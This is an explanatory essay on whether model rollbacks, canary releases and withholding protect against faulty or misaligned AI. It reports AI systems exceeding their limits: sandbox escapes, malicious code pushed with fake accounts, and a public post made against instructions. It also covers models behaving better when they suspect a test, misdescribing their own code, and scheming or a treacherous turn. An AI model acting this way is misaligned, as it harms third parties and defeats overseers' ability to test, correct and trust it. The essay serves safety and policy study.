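Businesses can partly protect themselves by testing each model update before they adopt it. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a three-part method. A "production contract" sets measurable requirements for the model's behaviour. Tests grouped by risk check those requirements separately for each group. A "compatibility gate" blocks the update if any group falls short, even if the average score has improved.

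In one example, a company that uses a model to write code might require more than 95% of the database programs to pass their tests, all structured data to have the correct format, and none of the code to fail a security check. An overall score could hide a serious failure in one of these groups.

The researchers tried the idea on seven Claude models with 25 prompts about authentication, data validation and structured output. They ran each prompt three to five times by hand through Claude's website. Results for database and authentication code were stable, while structured output varied more. Claude Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in extra data the prompt had not requested. Either change could break a program that expected a fixed format.

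This trial shows that the method can find incompatible answers, but it is much too small to measure how often updates cause them. If a fault occurs in one answer in five, there is a 33% chance that five runs will all look fine. By the rule of three, a company needs about 300 runs without a failure to be reasonably confident that fewer than 1% of answers have the wrong format. Chishti and colleagues also report that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They interpret this as a possible silent change by the provider, but ordinary sampling could also explain it. Developers who send requests directly to a model should test it that way rather than through the website, which adds its own prompt and settings.

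A compatibility gate can block an update only if the business uses a fixed snapshot that the provider has not yet retired. Otherwise the business has to adjust its prompts or move to another model, so it should keep test results for at least one alternative. The same tests are useful after a provider's rollback, which can also break software that depended on the newer version.

### What the law requires

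California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

These duties cover only severe events. Under SB 53, one example is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. On the known facts, neither ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025 nor the Claude Code faults of 2026 would likely qualify. A duty to report an incident also doesn't require a developer to be able to roll back, so a developer could meet the reporting deadline while the faulty model was still running.

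SB 53 could create such a duty indirectly. A section quoted by METR requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a company promised in that framework to keep a tested earlier version ready, it would be legally required to do so. The framework OpenAI uses for SB 53 contains no such promise. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

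Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a provider that fails to comply. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model themselves, as necessary, if its systemic risks become unacceptable.

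None of these EU measures requires providers to have an earlier model ready, but the possibility of an order gives them a commercial reason to prepare one, particularly if hospitals or emergency services depend on the current model.

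## Whether rollback protects against a misaligned model

The faults described so far were mostly accidents, such as a badly chosen reward or a misconfigured server. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. If it can also predict that they will withdraw it for misbehaving, it may behave well until it has a good chance of achieving those aims. Software engineers did not design canaries and rollbacks for this kind of fault.

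### The case for gradual deployment

OpenAI has argued for releasing more capable models step by step, a policy it calls iterative deployment. Its *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, contrasts two views of how AI will develop. On the first view, a world-changing system will arrive suddenly. Developers will have had nothing comparable to practise on, so they should treat today's models with far more caution than their abilities seem to require. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first declined to release. OpenAI now holds the second view, that each system is only somewhat more capable than the last and developers learn how to make the next one safe by studying the current one in real use.

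The strongest version of the argument is that tests can check only for faults somebody has thought of, while real use reveals others. If the developer releases each model gradually, those faults appear while they affect few people. The developer then restricts or reverses the release, writes a test for the fault, and corrects it before the next model arrives. People outside the company also get time to adapt. On this view, a developer that kept its models secret until it felt certain of them would learn less and would eventually release a much larger jump in ability all at once.

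OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which this worked inside the company. OpenAI had let some staff use a model that can work alone for very long periods, and monitored what it did. The model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's tests had not covered. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post a result only on the company's internal chat, but it also posted the result publicly on GitHub. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the ones they missed were minor. The company then restored limited access.

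The argument for gradual deployment depends on five premises.

1. The fault appears while the harm is still small.
2. People recognise the fault and act on it.
3. An earlier version does not have the fault.
4. Going back ends the harm.
5. The model does not influence the outcome.

Rolling back ordinary software also requires all of these, but engineers can take the fifth for granted because a bug does not react to the people looking for it.

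### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic reason to doubt that a misaligned model will reveal itself early. He described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and acts on its real aims once nobody can stop it. An AI has reason to behave well while people can still switch it off, whether its aims are good or bad, so good behaviour during that time is weak evidence that its aims are good.

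Bostrom imagines a world in which AI systems have fewer accidents as they become more intelligent. People reasonably conclude that more intelligent systems are safer, and rely on them more. Their safety record is accurate, but it comes entirely from a period in which misbehaviour would have failed. A staged rollout produces the same sort of record. Each stage shows how the model behaves under that stage's conditions, and the developer has to assume that it will behave the same way when it has more power.

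This argument applies only to a model that has aims beyond its current task, understands that people are training and testing it, and judges that waiting serves those aims better than acting now. *Scheming AIs* (2023), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines whether training could produce such a model, which Carlsmith calls a schemer. One reason to think it could is that many different long-term aims would give a model the same motive to perform well in training. But training might change the model's aims even while it plays along, which would defeat the purpose of scheming, and scheming takes extra reasoning that training may tend to remove. He put the probability at about 25% for models capable enough to scheme and trained by ordinary methods to pursue goals. This figure is his own judgement, and nobody has measured the true rate.

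A scheming model could pass a canary without recognising it. Canaries use real requests, so the model can't easily tell whether it is serving 1% of users or all of them. But most requests give a model nothing to gain by misbehaving, so one that waits for a rare, valuable opportunity will probably pass because none arises during the canary.

### What a good test result is worth

Before release, developers can test a model in as many high-stakes situations as they like, but the model may recognise them as artificial. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, has become common. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

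A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic has looked for an effect on the model's choices by examining its internal activity during automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post mainly criticizes Anthropic for giving little indication of how the choices changed. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the audits made the model look safer than it is.

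In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, and in some runs added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, and the comparison used only one task.

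Even so, a difference of this size would matter a great deal to a developer. If a model cheats in 34% of runs, the chance of seeing no cheating in 20 runs is about 1 in 4,000. If it cheats in 7% of runs, the chance is 23%. A developer who saw 20 clean runs could almost rule out the higher rate if the model behaved the same way everywhere, but would learn very little if it behaved better in tests.

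Anthropic's sandbox tests show both the promise of testing and this difficulty. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, an isolated environment for running a model, to see what its models would do. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. The tests found a serious fault, and its much lower rate in the later version is the kind of result gradual improvement should produce.

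Evaluation awareness could produce a similar result without any improvement. Suppose a model misbehaves in 39% of scenarios when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it comes to suspect a test 96% of the time, its measured rate will fall to 39% of 4%, or about 1.6%. The 96% comes from a different test, so this calculation shows only that the measured rates can't establish whether the model improved. Some evidence does suggest real improvement. Opus 5.5's rate in the same sandbox tests was 3.3%, almost as low as Mythos 5.2's, even though awareness of a test shaped its choices less often in Anthropic's audits.

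XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree on whether newer models did better because of better training or because they were aware of the test. Similarly, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Transformer, a publication about AI policy, points out that a model so aware of being evaluated might be pretending to be aligned.

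A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access and ran without the filters that Anthropic applies to its public models. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the task that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation, and gave bad reasons for thinking so.

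Bad behaviour in a test is therefore more informative than good behaviour. It shows that the model can misbehave, while a model that behaves well may be aligned or may have recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### What a clean canary leaves behind

This example uses assumed numbers, not estimates for any real model, to show the limits of a canary. Suppose that of 100 new models, 90 are sound, 5 misbehave in all kinds of situations, and 5 misbehave only in rare, high-stakes situations. A canary catches 95% of the models that misbehave everywhere and 5% of those that misbehave rarely, and it never flags a sound model.

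| Kind of model | Number | Share that the canary catches | Number that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90 | 0% | 90 |
| Misbehaves everywhere | 5 | 95% | 0.25 |
| Misbehaves only in rare, high-stakes situations | 5 | 5% | 4.75 |
| Total | 100 | | 95 |

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model is misaligned after a clean canary is the number of misaligned models that pass, divided by the number of all models that pass:

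(0.25 + 4.75)/95 ≈ 5.3%

The canary has reduced the probability that the model is misaligned from 10% to about 5%. But models that misbehave only when the stakes are high account for 95% of the remaining risk, up from half before the canary.

The result depends heavily on how common the rare kind is. If 1 model in 100 were of that kind instead of 5, and 94 were sound, a clean canary would leave a risk of about 1.3%. Nobody knows the true proportion, and canaries can't measure it because they seldom detect such models.

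Repeating the canary has limited value. If each one had an independent 5% chance of catching the rare kind, ten clean canaries in a row would still leave a risk of about 3.2%. If the model misbehaves only in situations that no canary contains, repetition would not reduce that risk at all. A single additional test that caught half of the remaining rare kind would reduce the risk more than the ten canaries would, to about 2.8%. Developers therefore have good reason to build realistic tests of high-stakes situations, despite the problem of evaluation awareness.

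If a model misbehaves only in rare, high-stakes situations, a canary release won't catch it until such a situation arises and the model misbehaves, and by then the harm may already be serious. Canary releases depend on faults appearing while the harm is small, which is a good assumption for models that misbehave everywhere but a poor one for models that misbehave rarely.

### Recognising the fault and acting on it

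The people deciding whether to roll back a model may see bad behaviour and still misjudge it. In AISI's recreations of the July incident, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that attacking would harm real people. Someone who read only its reasoning about a simulation might have dismissed the attack as honest confusion.

A model's account of its own work can mislead people too. In a modest example from the Fable 5.2 experiment, peralice first thought that the graders had wrongly marked some solutions as cheating, because the model described them as legitimate. The code turned out to use different numbers from those in the description. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

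A model can influence a rollback decision without intending to. Users who had become attached to GPT-4o campaigned for its return, and nothing suggests that the model intended this. Developers also use models to grade answers and write much of their code, so a fault shared by several models could affect the measurements needed to detect it. A developer can reduce this risk by having people check a random sample of the grades and by using graders from a different model family.

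Rollback also requires someone willing to act on incomplete evidence. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that the company's 2025 essay subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A scheming model would be especially dangerous under that rule, since it would avoid producing such evidence. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that employees of leading AI companies told Axios they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

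OpenAI acted on the evidence when it paused access to its long-running model, even though the known harm was slight. But that model's actions were conspicuous, and only the company's own staff lost access. Pausing a popular public model over ambiguous evidence would be a harder decision.

### Whether an earlier version is safer

A rollback can remove misalignment only if the earlier version is better aligned, which is sometimes the case. For example, OpenAI's long-running model kept looking for ways around restrictions where its predecessors would have stopped and returned to the user, so reverting to one of them would have removed this fault.

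A rollback can restore a model that is less safe than the one it replaces. If Anthropic rolled Mythos 5.2 back to Mythos 5 because of a new fault, it would restore a model that broke out of its sandbox limits about 12 times as often in tests. A developer may also have replaced the earlier version because it was less safe. Before any release, a developer should record which earlier version scored best on each serious fault, since the most recent earlier version may not be the right one to restore.

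Two versions may also share a fault because they were trained in similar ways. A company often trains several models from the same base with similar rewards, and traits can pass from one model to the next through training data. Järviniemi and colleagues found behaviour similar to Mythos 5's in models from other companies, so even switching to a competitor's model might not remove the fault.

In the example with 100 models, the canary catches five of the ten misaligned ones. If half of those five have predecessors with the same fault, rolling back to the previous version fixes only two or three of the ten.

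A shared history also affects the risk over a series of releases. If ten models each had an independent 5.3% chance of being misaligned after a clean canary, the chance that at least one was misaligned would be about 42%. That chance is lower for models with a shared history, because they tend to be sound or misaligned together. But if one is misaligned, the version before it probably is too.

Even a misaligned earlier version may be less dangerous if it is less capable. Rolling back to it can limit the model's capabilities while researchers investigate.

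### Harm before release and after rollback

A new model can affect the world before its public canary, during training, testing and often months of use by the company's staff. In 2026, several serious incidents happened at those stages.

| Stage | Incident | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own testing | Unreleased OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and strengthened the isolation of its systems |
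| Testing by an outside body | Mythos 5 acted against real people in AISI's test | AISI improved its isolation and monitoring |
| Use by the developer's staff | OpenAI's long-running model posted a result publicly against instructions | OpenAI paused access and built new safeguards |

Rolling back a public product could not have prevented any of these. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI held back some of its larger training runs for more than two weeks. For a misaligned model, the equivalent of a canary release has to start inside the company, with limits on what the model can access during its first test.

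Stopping the model doesn't always end the harm. OpenAI quickly closed the public post its long-running model had made, but other people had already seen it. The post described a faster way to train a small language model, and six later record-setting entries in a public contest credited it. The post was useful and hurt nobody, but closing it would have been just as ineffective if it had contained a password or instructions for making a weapon. AISI (2026) reports that Mythos 5's attempt to insert malicious code caused no real-world harm, but if the maintainer had accepted the code, it would have stayed in the project after AISI shut the model down.

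A more capable model might also copy its own weights to machines that the developer doesn't control. A rollback would then change only the developer's own service, as it would if the developer had published the weights.

### One chance or many

Some researchers think that learning from small failures will not work when it matters most. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time a system is powerful enough that a failure would kill everyone, leaving nobody to roll the system back or learn from the mistake.

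Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that there may be no second chance at that point, but argued that people can learn useful things from earlier experiments and failures. The disagreement then depends on how many informative failures will happen before that point, and whether the fixes for them will still work on much more capable models.

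OpenAI's experience offers some support for Christiano. The company found that when a model improved on tests built from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in later internal use. But that was the same model a few weeks later, a much smaller change than the one Yudkowsky has in mind. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems. One researcher told Axios that models more intelligent than people will be able to deceive them, and that many current methods will then stop working.

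*On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) separates cases in which one AI system could take over alone from those in which several would have to act together. If a single model can't succeed alone, people may still have time to roll it back after a failed attempt, but withdrawing one model may not be enough if many copies and versions share the same aims.

Frequent updates could give a misaligned model reason to act early, while it is weaker and people can more easily stop it. OpenAI is retiring GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT after less than six months, so a misaligned model in its position that waited a year for a better opportunity would be retired first. This reasoning fails if the model expects its successor to have the same aims, because it could then leave the successor to act.

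Defenders of gradual deployment can also point out that most known misbehaviour has been crude. Creating fake accounts to pressure a programmer and posting a result in public, for example, are easy to notice afterwards. The record is biased because subtle misbehaviour is less likely to be noticed. But if models were becoming good at hiding misaligned aims, many clumsy attempts would probably appear first, and a developer that looked for them would have a chance to respond. Fable 5.2's better behaviour when it was told about a benchmark may be an early sign of such attempts.

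Rollback also gives a company time to respond, even when it doesn't remove the underlying fault. During its pause in 2026, OpenAI wrote tests and built a monitor that it didn't have before. A pause is less useful if the company only waits for complaints to fade, or if competitors release similar models in the meantime.

### Withholding a model

A developer can avoid some of these problems by not releasing the model. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Kanchwala, in *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which covered staying within its authority and reporting what it had done.

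OpenAI avoided several difficulties of a rollback by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra from release. No customers had built products on it, no users had become attached to it, and the previous model was still running for everyone. OpenAI based the decision on bad test results, and the possibility that the model may have recognized that it was being tested is not a reason to dismiss them. But users went without whatever the model did better, and OpenAI did not learn how it would have behaved in public use.

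| Decision | What it prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back after release | Further harm from the public service | Harm already done, and the model inside the company |
| Withhold from the public | Harm to and through ordinary users | Risks from testing and internal use |
| Stop training | Risks from the next, more capable model | Risks from models that already exist |

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe those models can be released safely. Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to keep the most capable models inside the companies and sell only products made with their help. OpenAI's 2025 essay had already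 suggested releasing tools developed by an AI instead of the AI itself if the risks became too great.

Keeping a model internal protects the public from ordinary misuse, but it is a weaker defence against misalignment. Staff may give an internal model access to valuable code, large amounts of computing power and the training of its successors, which few outside users could offer. Fewer people would see how it behaves, too. In April 2025, ChatGPT's users noticed its flattery within days, after OpenAI's tests had missed it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

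Withholding a model, like rolling one back, depends on the developer's judgement. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for withholding the model but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. OpenAI could have interpreted the same two results differently and released the model, and the public would probably have learned of the results only afterwards.
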